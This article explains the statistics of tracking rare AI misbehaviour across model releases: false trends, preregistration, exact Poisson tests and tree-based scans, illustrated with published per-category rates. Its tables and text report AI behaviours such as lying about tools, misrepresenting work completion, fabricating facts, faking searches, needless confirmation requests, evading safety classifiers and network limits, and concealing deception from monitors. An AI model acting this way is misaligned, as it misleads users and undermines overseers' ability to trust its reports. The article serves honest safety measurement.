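# Multiple comparisons and sequential monitoring when tracking many rare AI misbehaviours over time

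## Why tracking many rare behaviours produces false trends

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now replace them every few months or faster. Each version that goes into use is a release. At every release, the developer wants to know whether the new model misbehaves more or less than the last one. Misbehaviour takes many forms, such as inventing the output of a tool or helping a user plan a crime, and each form that the developer defines and counts separately is a behaviour category. To measure a category, the developer samples the model's responses and has a grader decide whether each one belongs to it. The grader can be a person, but at this scale it is nearly always another model. The category's rate is the number of flagged responses divided by the number graded.

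The developer then checks whether each category rose or fell. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports an improvement in long conversations about biological weapons and regressions on surveillance and influence operations.

Many of the rates are tiny. In internal use of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic saw attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. Developers therefore often give rates per 100,000 assistant turns (single responses by the model). At a rate of 5 per 100,000, a sample of 20,000 responses contains one flagged response on average, and often contains none. Counts this small vary a good deal by chance, so someone who compares dozens of them at every release will find apparent changes that are only chance variation.

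### Who tracks what in 2026

Anthropic runs an automated behavioural audit before it releases a model. For Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, an investigator model probed the new model in about 3,200 simulated sessions, and a judge model scored the transcripts on "several dozen dimensions". *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of an earlier round, reports roughly 30 dimensions and 2,300 sessions. The results are average scores out of 10, not rates, and they depend on the scenarios Anthropic wrote, so the company treats them as useful mainly for comparing models. It compares each new model with several older ones. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

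The security company Gray Swan also tests models from many developers. In early December 2026 its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models, with recent scores ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Cheating at these rates is much more common than one in 10,000, but there are still many possible comparisons, since 20 models make 190 pairs on that benchmark alone.

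To measure alignment, OpenAI combines fixed test sets, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing (*How we measure alignment*, 2026). Its work on deployment has also produced public rates by category for successive releases, so statistical methods can be tried on real figures.

### OpenAI's production rates

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour over four deployments in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Their main aim was to predict how often each model would misbehave after release, by replaying old conversations with the unreleased model and measuring misbehaviour in its new replies. To check these forecasts, they also measured the actual rates after release, which are the rates that matter for tracking.

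The samples differ in size and in length of time:

| Release | Sampling window | Conversations (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 |

All four are "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort, and it labelled only the final assistant turn of each conversation. The sample covers ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. It excludes Temporary Chats, employee and Enterprise traffic, the API (which other software uses to call the models), the coding product Codex, and any conversation with a file attached. The rates therefore cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic and depend on the labels of one imperfect grader.

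Nine categories have printed rates for all four releases, and the other eleven have them only for the last two. All figures are per 100,000 assistant turns.

| Behaviour category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
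| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Mental health | – | – | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | – | – | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Has evaluation awareness | – | – | 10.3 | 2.2 |
| Claims background work | – | – | 16.0 | 8.3 |
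| Calculator hacking | – | – | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Confirmation hacking | – | – | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Claims real-world experiences | – | – | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| Lying about tools | – | – | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Conceals uncertainty | – | – | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | – | – | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | – | – | 267.7 | 322.3 |

Calculator hacking means that the model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Confirmation hacking means that the model asks the user for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. A response counts as evaluation awareness if the model's written reasoning mentions being in a test.

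The paper reports rates and rounded sample sizes, but not the counts behind each rate. Multiplying the two gives approximate counts that are good enough for illustration. For example, GPT-5's extremism rate of 0.1 would mean a fifth of an event in 200,000 conversations, so the actual number of conversations must be larger.

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, thirteen of the 20 rates rose and seven fell. A few of these changes are far too large to be sampling luck. For example, responses flagged for lying about tools went from about 130 in 200,000 to about 1,450 in 700,000, when an unchanged rate would have produced about 455. Most of the other changes need closer examination.

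### What a test of one category can tell

For example, the rate of flagged self-harm responses fell from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000 conversations. A press release could call that a drop of a quarter, but the rates come from roughly 10 flagged responses in 200,000 conversations and 26 in 700,000.

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, here that both releases have the same underlying rate, meaning the rate that an unlimited sample of the same traffic would show. If that is true, the 36 events are split between the two samples by chance, and the GPT-5.2 sample, which has two ninths of the conversations, should contain 8 of them on average. It contained 10. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The usual exact test gives about 0.4 here, so two releases with the same rate would show a gap at least this large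 about four times in ten. This does not mean there is a 40% chance that the rate stayed the same, because the p-value is calculated by assuming that it did.

Analysts conventionally declare a change when the p-value falls below 0.05. If nothing has changed, this threshold is meant to limit the probability of declaring a change anyway (a false positive) to 5% per test.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. For self-harm, the interval is about 2.4 to 9.2 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 2.4 to 5.4 for GPT-5.4. The data are consistent with the rate having fallen by half or risen by half.

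A count of zero does not rule out a real problem. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that a behaviour with a true rate of about 3 per 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples, so a sample of that size misses it 5% of the time. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its experiments at about one message in 200,000. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains no event 37% of the time.

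Power is the probability that a test detects a change that really happened, and it can be very low for rare events. Suppose a behaviour doubles from 1 to 2 per 100,000 and the developer grades 200,000 responses at each release, so the expected counts are two and four. An exact test at the 5% level would detect that doubling about one time in twenty. For the test to detect it, the counts would have to rise from something like zero to six, or one to eight, so the published change would be several times the true one. If the behaviour instead doubled from 50 to 100 per 100,000, the same samples would contain about 100 and 200 events, and the test would almost always detect the change.

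### The arithmetic of chance

Suppose the developer now tests all 20 categories at the 5% level, for a release where nothing changed. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly showing no change. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 do so is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves about a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

Half of those false changes will look like improvements. Each category has a 2.5% chance of showing a false improvement, so with 20 categories, a developer who had changed nothing would have about a 40% chance of being able to report, with a valid p-value, that at least one misbehaviour had become significantly rarer.

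Tracking 20 categories over four releases takes 60 tests, because each category has three release-to-release comparisons. If nothing changed, 5% of the tests, or three, would be false positives on average.

Real categories are not independent, since one response can count both as lying about tools and as misrepresenting work completion. When categories move together, the chance of at least one false positive is usually below 64%, but the false positives come in clusters. The average of three false positives in 60 tests does not depend on independence. Both figures assume that each test has a false positive rate of exactly 5%. Exact tests on very small counts usually have a lower rate, while approximations meant for large counts can have a rate above or below 5%.

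### Four ways comparisons multiply

The number of comparisons grows with the number of categories, releases, repeated looks at the data and choices made during analysis. Rarity makes the problem worse in every case because a count can only change by whole events. In a sample of 200,000 responses, one extra flagged response adds 0.5 per 100,000, which is a 50% rise for a category at 1 per 100,000 but only a 0.2% rise for a category at 250 per 100,000.

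Each new category adds a test, and creating categories by splitting old ones also leaves fewer events in each. Splitting the 26 self-harm events for GPT-5.4 into four narrower kinds would leave six or seven in each. The developer would have four chances of a false positive instead of one, and much less power to detect a real change in any one category.

Each new release adds another round of tests, and neighbouring rounds share data. A count that is high by chance creates a false regression at one release and a false improvement at the next, when the count drops back. These swings are large for rare behaviours. If two identical releases each have an expected count of two events, one will show at least double the other's count nearly two times in three.

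A developer can check the rates every week or every day during a deployment, and each check is another chance for a false alarm, so repeating an ordinary 5% test raises the overall chance of a false alarm above 5%. The GPT-5.2 sample averages about 27,000 conversations a week. At a rate of 5 per 100,000, an average week would include between one and two responses flagged for self-harm. Even if the model did not change, the weekly rate would be zero about one week in four, and 11 per 100,000 or more about one week in six. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, rates varied more within a deployment than between neighbouring deployments. Chance may not explain all of that variation, since OpenAI also updated system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) while the models were in use.

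Choices made during analysis are the hardest comparisons to count, because a reader sees only the analysis that the developer kept. An analyst has to decide which weeks to include, whether to merge similar categories, and how large a change to mention. The reasonable options mostly agree when counts are large, but may not when counts are small. Suppose a category goes from no flagged responses to four, in samples of equal size. The raw ratio is infinite. Williams and colleagues add half an event to each count before taking ratios, a standard correction called Jeffreys smoothing, which would make this a ninefold rise. Laplace smoothing, which adds a whole event, would make it fivefold. Their largest ratio in the nine fully reported categories, a 17.9-fold rise in extremism from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, starts from a rate of 0.1 per 100,000 and is sensitive to this choice. An analyst who makes such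 choices after seeing the results can find a false trend without running any extra formal tests. Preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before looking at the outcomes, is meant to prevent this.

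## Fixing the categories and comparisons before looking

A developer can remove most of this freedom by writing a tracking plan before anyone sees counts from the new release. This is easy to do before release, when the model has no traffic yet. The timing matters because, as Patra and Jha's *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains, a 5% false-positive rate holds only if the analyst monitored, selected and analysed the data as the test assumes. The paper cites a study of psychology articles in which 96% of ordinary articles reported a positive result for their first hypothesis, against 44% of Registered Reports, which a journal accepts before the results exist. Some of that gap may come from researchers saving riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports.

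*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that registration matters even when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because cheap reruns let an analyst keep trying until they get the result they want. Registries for meta-analyses exist for the same reason, since anyone can easily reanalyse published studies. A developer can still lie about when it looked at the data, but a dated public plan makes lying riskier.

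### What the plan has to settle

When a model is the grader, its prompt in practice defines each behaviour category. Some categories overlap, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting work completion. A developer who can redraw the boundary between them after release can move responses out of whichever category became more frequent. The plan should therefore include the full prompt and a rule for responses that fit two categories.

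The unit counted also affects the rate. Williams and colleagues graded one assistant turn per conversation, while some of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) grade every assistant message in a simulated conversation. If a model misbehaves in one turn out of 10,000 and its average conversation grows from 10 turns to 15, the rate per turn stays the same but the number of incidents per conversation rises by 50%. A developer with both figures can choose which to report. A heavy user who repeats a request 30 times can also supply 30 events that are not independent. In drug safety, the Sentinel Initiative's *TreeScan Basics*, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) monitoring programme, addresses this by letting each patient contribute only one event to a group of related outcomes during follow-up.

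Williams and colleagues chose days 7 to 21 after GPT-5.4's release as the measurement window, leaving out the first week, when people may be trying out the new model. Because rates vary so much within a deployment, an analyst who chooses the two weeks after seeing the data can use that choice to get a higher or lower rate.

The grader needs the most detailed description. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) tested how much the setup of a labelling model can bias a result. They gave 20 models two tasks with known answers. One was to estimate how many peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written, where the answer should be none. The other was to say which of two days of eating had fewer calories, where the second day should be the answer half the time. Each model ran under 11 combinations of prompt, sampling settings and batching.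 A combination counted as a hack if it moved the result at least three percentage points in the wanted direction. Hacks that worked on one model failed on the next one released in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second. In the preregistered part of the study, six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on the next one.

Three percentage points is 3,000 per 100,000, about nine times the highest rate in OpenAI's table, so a much smaller shift in a grader could create a trend. Thomas and colleagues recommend registering the whole setup and running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. In release tracking, the grader has to stay the same instead, since a new one can change the counts by itself, and only the new release's traffic is unseen. The developer should record the grader's version, prompt, reasoning effort and sampling settings,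 and how unparseable labels are handled. An outside tester has less control because, as *RegCheck* (2026) warns, providers may change a deployed model or its system prompt without notice. The tester should therefore keep the transcripts so that old and new responses can be regraded together.

The choice of baseline release can change the size of a difference between models, or even reverse it. GPT-5.4's rate for hate was more than double GPT-5.2's but close to GPT-5.1's. For harassment, GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 but better than GPT-5.1. On a set of deliberately difficult prompts, OpenAI judged 79.0% of GPT-5.4's responses acceptable, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.2 and 70.6% for GPT-5.1. The plan should name the baseline release and its version, because OpenAI compares new models with the latest versions of old ones and notes that their scores may differ from those at launch.

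Analysts also need to choose the direction of the test and the smallest change that matters before seeing the counts. A two-sided test checks for a change in either direction, while a one-sided test checks only for a rise, or only for a fall, and is more sensitive in that direction. Choosing the side after seeing the counts raises a 5% false-positive rate to 10%. Patra and Jha also describe the "smallest effect size of interest", the smallest change that anyone would care about, which researchers set in advance. Common behaviours need this cutoff because large samples can make small changes statistically significant. Fabricated facts rose by a factor of only 1.2 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from 267.7 to 322.3 per 100,000, yet chance alone would produce so large a gap only about once in 10,000 times. Williams and colleagues single out changes of at least 1.5 times, which would exclude this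 rise. A developer who sets the cutoff afterwards can put it just below the best improvement and just above the worst regression. A developer might reasonably set a lower cutoff for sexual content involving minors than for needless requests for confirmation.

The plan also has to list the family, which is the set of comparisons that share one error rate, because corrections for multiple testing depend on how many comparisons there are. Adding a second baseline doubles that number. If the plan doesn't fix the family in advance, an analyst can leave out the categories that did not change, which makes the correction milder for the rest. The developer should mark a few categories in the family as primary and base its main claims on them. The others are exploratory. The developer still publishes results for all of them, but treats a change in one as a reason to investigate, and can make that category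 primary for the next release.

Finally, the plan needs a rule for retiring a measure. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5 on two sets of tests, Anti-Scheming and Memory, that check whether a monitor can spot misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning. OpenAI read examples and concluded that much of the decline probably came from mismatches between the monitor and the answer grader. It will drop both sets from future system cards until it has repaired them. OpenAI's reasons are sensible and openly stated, but it might never have looked as closely at a measure that had improved because of the same flaw. Running the old and repaired versions side by side for one release would link the earlier results to the later ones.

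### When splitting or merging changes the verdict

In OpenAI's table, calculator hacking rose from 11.0 to 35.2 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while confirmation hacking fell from 45.0 to 17.6. With samples of 200,000 and 700,000, the counts are roughly 22 and 246 for calculator hacking, and 90 and 123 for confirmation hacking. Both changes are far larger than chance would explain. A developer could reasonably put both behaviours in one category for shortcuts that avoid the user's task. If no response counts as both, the merged rate falls from 56.0 to 52.8. A gap that large would occur more often than not if the true rate had not changed, so the merged category would hide the tripling of calculator hacking.

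Splitting a category can also hide a change. If a category goes from 20 events to 40 in samples of equal size, the exact test gives a p-value of about 0.01. If the same category is split into four narrower ones that each go from 5 events to 10, each change has a p-value of 0.30.

An analyst who splits a category because the merged result was disappointing uses the same data to choose a comparison and to test it. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, made a tool fail at eight different rates and measured the length of three small models' explanations. The hypothesis was that explanations would get longer as failures became rarer, then collapse. When the five prompting conditions were pooled, explanations only got shorter. Mao then split the results by condition, found the predicted rise in one of the five, with a plateau instead of the collapse, and concluded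 that the hypothesis had survived in a sharper form. That condition matches the hypothesis best, since it makes the model explain every failure at once. But with five conditions and a loosely defined prediction, one partial match is weak evidence unless the analysis plan had named that condition beforehand.

### OpenAI's preregistered study of GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4. The hypotheses concern forecasts rather than trends, but the researchers had to make most of the choices a trend study requires, and their revisions are public.

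H1, the primary hypothesis, was that the simulated deployment would forecast the rates of the 20 categories better than assuming GPT-5.2's rates would continue. H2 was that it would also beat forecasts based on Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI has such prompts for only nine categories. H3 was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or higher.

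For H1 and H2 they scored each forecast by its binomial negative log-likelihood. If a forecast rate is p, and the grader flags K of N responses, the score per response is

NLL = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed count under the forecast, so a lower score is better. On average over repeated samples, no forecast scores better than the true rate. For lying about tools, the simulation forecast 198.2 per 100,000, GPT-5.2's rate was 65.0, and the actual rate was 206.8. The simulation's score was 0.00097 lower than the score from using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast.

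They then averaged the differences in scores across categories and used an exact sign-flip test. If neither method is better, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the test computes the average for every possible combination of plus and minus signs. The p-value is the share of combinations that favour the simulation at least as much as the real data do. Twenty categories give just over a million combinations, but nine give only 2^9 = 512, so H2's p-value could not have been lower than 1/512, or about 0.002.

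The analysis went through three stages:

| Stage | H1 p-value | H2 p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March 2026 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected analysis, outcomes known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The first revision came after GPT-5.4's release. The team had made the simulation more realistic, so it registered new forecasts but kept the categories, window, hypotheses, score and tests. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so they could not have tuned the forecasts to fit, though readers have to trust them on this because OpenAI held the data throughout. The first registration may also have come a day after the release. The paper dates it to 6 March and describes that as before the release, but the system card is dated 5 March, and the window opened on 12 March, day seven, which implies the same release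 date. The blinding protects the test whichever date is right.

The second revision corrected two errors that the team found after seeing the outcomes. A mistake in the code had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse than they should have been. Someone had also copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the H1 baseline look far too low when GPT-5.4's rate turned out to be 322.3. Recomputing the score from the published rates shows that correcting this figure accounts for the entire change in H1's average between the second and third stages.

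Both corrections made the team's own method look worse, so manipulation is unlikely. The result still does not count as confirmatory, because people look harder for errors when a result surprises them, and the 5% guarantee does not account for that. According to the paper, the final H2 "should not be described as confirmatory even though p < 0.05". The blind analysis of H2 gave p = 0.006 but used a faulty baseline, and the analysis with the right baseline gave p = 0.047 but was not blind, so neither settles H2.

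The study's result also depended on the choice of score. The simulation beat the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was worse. Differences in this score are larger for common behaviours, so fabricated facts contributed about 70 times as much to the total as extremism did, even though extremism's rate had risen more than fivefold. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favoured the simulation. Williams and colleagues say they care more about large multiplicative errors than absolute ones, but they chose the likelihood score because it suits statistical testing. That is a fair reason, but it means the test mostly doesn't measure the errors they care about most. A developer concerned mainly with rare behaviours should decide, before the data arrive, to test them separately or to use a score that gives them more weight.

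### Behaviours first noticed in the data

A plan can only list behaviours that someone has thought of. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the developer had no category for it. The sample that led someone to add a category cannot also be used to confirm that the behaviour has become more common, because people tend to notice a behaviour in a sample where it happens to be frequent.

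For example, suppose an auditor reads samples from two releases, looking for 100 narrow behaviours. None of the behaviours has changed, and each appears twice per sample on average. By chance, one or two of the 100 will appear at least six times in the new sample. The auditor will notice, name and test those behaviours, and each will seem to have tripled. In a fresh sample, they would again average two cases each.

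The remedy is to discover a behaviour in one set of responses and confirm it in another. The auditor reads the first set freely, writes a definition of the behaviour and freezes a grader prompt for it. The grader then counts the behaviour in the second set, which contains unused responses from both releases. All of one user's conversations should go into the same set, or near-copies of the case that prompted the category will turn up in the confirmation set.

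Sentinel Initiative advises against splitting a dataset to validate a finding. Each half has less power, and two random halves share the same biases, so agreement between them does not show that either is right. Both problems apply to rare behaviours, where halving a sample with 26 events leaves about 13 in each half. But a chatbot developer usually has far more traffic than it has graded, so it can draw a new sample from later weeks instead of dividing the old one. A later sample is also less likely to be affected by a temporary cause, such as a prompt that spread on social media for a few days. The next release provides the cleanest confirmation. For example, OpenAI had already described calculator hacking in research on GPT-5.1, so its rise between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was measured in different data from those that revealed it.

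### A bound for behaviours nobody found

An audit that finds nothing new may still have missed a type of misbehaviour. For H3, Williams and colleagues preregistered a bound on how common an undiscovered type could be. The bound assumes that a release introduces at most 10 new types and that the audit needs 10 occurrences to detect one. It allows at most a 5% chance of missing any sufficiently common type.

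They first divide the 5% equally among the 10 possible types, which allows 0.5% for each. They then look for the lowest rate θ at which a type would appear fewer than 10 times in the sample with a probability of at most 0.5%:

P[Binomial(700,000, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.05 / 10 = 0.005

Counts of events this rare nearly follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events. A Poisson count with a mean of 20 has a 0.5% probability of falling below 10. So the threshold θ is the rate at which the sample contains 20 cases on average, which is 20 / 700,000, or about 2.86 per 100,000. The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). With 10 types at 0.5% each, the chance that any type at or above the threshold appears fewer than 10 times is at most 5%, whether or not the types are related. This controls the family-wise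 error rate, the probability of at least one error in the family.

The limit of 10 types has little effect on the threshold. Allowing 100 types raises it only to about 3.4 per 100,000. Sample size matters much more. With the 200,000 conversations available for earlier releases, the threshold would have been 10 per 100,000.

The critical assumption is that the audit detects every new type that occurs at least 10 times, which could mean finding 10 conversations in 700,000. If the audit detected each case only half the time, independently, and still needed 10 detected cases, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000. If it could not detect a type at all, for example because the model's reasoning concealed the deception, it could not bound that type's rate, however common the type was. The evidence for recall is thin. The audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release,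 but that behaviour was fairly common, and the authors call this "limited positive evidence". A developer could test recall directly by planting known cases of a behaviour that the auditing system has never seen.

The bound depends on the registered rubric for deciding what counts as a distinct type as much as on the arithmetic. A behaviour with 14 occurrences is above the detection limit if it counts as one type, but below it if it is split into two types of seven. The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new type, which supports H3 as long as these assumptions hold.

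### Searching a hierarchy of categories

The developer often does not know in advance whether a change will appear in one narrow category or across several related ones. Drug-safety researchers have the same problem, since a vaccine might cause one specific kind of seizure or convulsions in general. They use the tree-based scan statistic, which tests narrow and broad categories together under one error rate. According to *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Martin Kulldorff proposed the method in 2003 for tracking deaths from occupational disease, and drug-safety researchers began using it in 2013.

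The analyst arranges the categories in a tree before collecting the data. The narrowest categories are the leaves, related leaves join into branches, and every leaf or branch is a node. Maro, Dashevsky and Kulldorff (2017), in *Postlicensure Medical Product Safety Data-Mining*, used a tree with 7,306 nodes, built from 6,551 diagnosis codes. Their method compares two groups, so it can also compare two releases of an AI model.

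Suppose a node has n flagged responses from both releases together, c of them from the new one, and the new release supplied a share q of all graded responses. If nothing has changed, c should be about nq. When c is larger than that, the node's log-likelihood ratio is

LLR = c log[c / (nq)] + (n − c) log[(n − c) / (n(1 − q))]

When c is not larger, the node scores zero. The test statistic is the highest score anywhere in the tree. To estimate how high it would go by chance, the analyst simulates, say, 999 datasets in which nothing changed and records the highest score in each. Each simulation assigns every flagged response to the new release with probability q. If the real maximum ranks fifth highest among all 1,000, the p-value is 0.005. Comparing the real maximum with the simulated maxima corrects for searching the whole tree. Sentinel Initiative explains that dividing the 5% by the number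 of nodes would be too strict, because a branch contains the same events as its leaves.

In OpenAI's approximate counts for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, with q equal to 7/9, calculator hacking scores about 18.8 alone, but a branch that merges it with confirmation hacking scores zero. Hate scores 11.6 and extremism 3.4, while a branch containing both scores 14.4. With 20 categories and a few branches, the 5% threshold would be roughly 4, so extremism would not raise an alert alone, but the branch containing it would. The scan therefore finds both narrow and broad changes without anyone deciding how to group the categories after seeing the results. This example is not a test of the method, because whoever chose its branches had already seen the rates.

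The tree-based scan works at very large scale. *Safety signal identification for COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccination using tree-based scan statistics* (2023) covered more than 60,000 possible adverse events. Park, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection*, simulated drug reports with a hierarchy of adverse events and found that, of the methods they compared, only the tree-based scan kept false positives at the intended rate. No method was consistently best at finding real signals.

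Low counts remain a problem for the scan. In one simulation by Maro and colleagues, fainting occurred about 31 times per 100,000 vaccine doses over eight weeks. With a million doses, the scan had 90% power to detect 10 extra cases per 100,000, but only 17% power to detect five. Li and colleagues also report that small samples with zero background counts can inflate the false-positive rate in one common version of the scan, and that researchers have developed a variant for data with many zeros.

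A developer must also fix several other details in advance. The scan described here finds only increases, so a search for improvements needs a second scan with the releases swapped, and the two must share the 5%. Branch totals should count a response once even if it belongs to two leaves. The version that Park and colleagues used compares each node with the rest of the tree rather than with the number of graded responses, so it would raise no alert if misbehaviour doubled in every category at once. That is useful if the overall level may have changed for an uninteresting reason, but it is the wrong choice for a developer who wants to know whether the model got worse.

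Drug-safety analysts treat an alert as the start of an investigation. The Sentinel Initiative first checks whether an alert matches a known side effect, then asks what bias could have produced it, and writes the plan for the follow-up analysis in advance. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* describes three completed FDA studies, of semaglutide, erenumab and filgrastim, in which reviewers classed none of the alerts as a new safety signal. For a model release, the equivalent first checks are whether the category was already known to be rising, and whether the users or the grader changed along with the model.

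## Testing whether one rare behaviour changed between two releases

Once the plan has fixed a category, a baseline and a sample, comparing two releases requires only the number of flagged responses and the sample size for each. The standard test for such data dates from 1940, and an analyst can run it in a spreadsheet.

### From two counts to one split

Suppose the grader flags X₀ of N₀ turns from the old release and X₁ of N₁ from the new one, and the underlying rates are λ₀ and λ₁. If the turns are independent, each count has a binomial distribution. At very low rates this is almost the same as a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Even for fabricated facts, the most common category in OpenAI's table, the binomial and Poisson variances differ by only 0.3%. Real turns are not fully independent, so counts vary more than these distributions imply, and the methods below somewhat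 understate the uncertainty.

The analyst wants to know the ratio R = λ₁/λ₀, but the counts also depend on how common the behaviour is overall. Treating the total n = X₀ + X₁ as fixed removes that second unknown. Write μ₀ = N₀λ₀ and μ₁ = N₁λ₁ for the expected counts. The probability of seeing exactly a and b events is

P(X₀ = a, X₁ = b) = (e^−μ₀ μ₀^a / a!) × (e^−μ₁ μ₁^b / b!)

The total is itself Poisson, with mean μ₀ + μ₁. Dividing by the probability of the observed total cancels the exponentials and leaves a binomial distribution:

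P(X₁ = b | n) = [n! / (b! (n − b)!)] π^b (1 − π)^(n − b), where π = μ₁ / (μ₀ + μ₁) = N₁R / (N₀ + N₁R)

Each flagged response therefore belongs to the new release with probability π. If the rate has not changed, R is 1 and π is the new release's share of the graded turns, however rare the behaviour is. In *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009), Cousins, Hymes and Tucker trace the test to Przyborowski and Wilenski and apply it to particle physics. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) uses the same reduction to compare failure rates observed over different lengths of time.

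The exact conditional test computes the probability that a binomial count with that π would be at least as extreme as the observed X₁. For a two-sided p-value, an analyst can double the smaller tail or add up the probabilities of all outcomes no more likely than the observed one. The tracking plan should name one of these conventions, because they agree when the samples are equal in size but can differ when they are not. For the self-harm counts, 10 in 200,000 and 26 in 700,000, doubling the smaller tail gives 0.53 and adding up the probabilities gives 0.42.

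To get a 95% interval for R, the analyst finds every value of π that the test would not reject at the 5% level, then converts the two endpoints with R = (N₀/N₁) × π/(1 − π). The interval for π is called the Clopper–Pearson interval, and it corresponds to the test that uses the doubled p-value.

### Six events against eighteen

Suppose a developer grades 50,000 turns from each release and finds 6 flagged responses in the old one and 18 in the new one. The rates are 12 and 36 per 100,000. If nothing changed, each of the 24 events was equally likely to come from either release, like 24 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of six or fewer from the old release is

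(1 + 24 + 276 + 2,024 + 10,626 + 42,504 + 134,596) / 2^24 = 190,051 / 16,777,216 = 0.0113

Doubling gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.023.

The new release supplied 18 of the 24 events, or 75%. The Clopper–Pearson limits for π are 0.533 and 0.902. The probability of 18 or more events is 2.5% at the lower limit, and the probability of 18 or fewer is 2.5% at the upper limit. The samples are the same size, so the limits for the ratio of the rates are 0.533/0.467 = 1.14 and 0.902/0.098 = 9.2. The observed rate tripled, but the data are compatible with anything from a 14% rise to a ninefold rise, so a claim that misbehaviour "tripled" should include that range.

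When the sample sizes differ, only the conversion changes. For self-harm, the limits for π are 0.548 and 0.858, and multiplying the odds, π/(1 − π), by 200,000/700,000 gives a ratio between 0.35 and 1.73.

Comparing separate intervals for the two releases is a poor substitute for this calculation. In the example, the exact 95% intervals are 4.4 to 26 per 100,000 for the old release and 21 to 57 for the new one. They overlap, although the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.

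### Why ordinary error bars fail

The usual error bar treats a count as normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to its square root. Williams and colleagues draw bars of one standard error, as is common, but these mean little for the rarest categories. GPT-5.2's extremism rate of 0.8 per 100,000 has a standard error of about 0.6, so the 95% interval would run from −0.4 to 2.0, even though a rate can't be negative. An exact 95% interval for two events in 200,000 turns runs from 0.1 to 3.6 per 100,000.

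The impossible negative rate is easy to spot, but a worse problem is that the bar's width comes from the same small count as the estimate. A sample that happens to contain too few events gives both a low estimate and a narrow bar. If the expected count is one, 37% of samples contain no events and give a bar of zero width. The "95%" interval then contains the true value in only 63% of samples.

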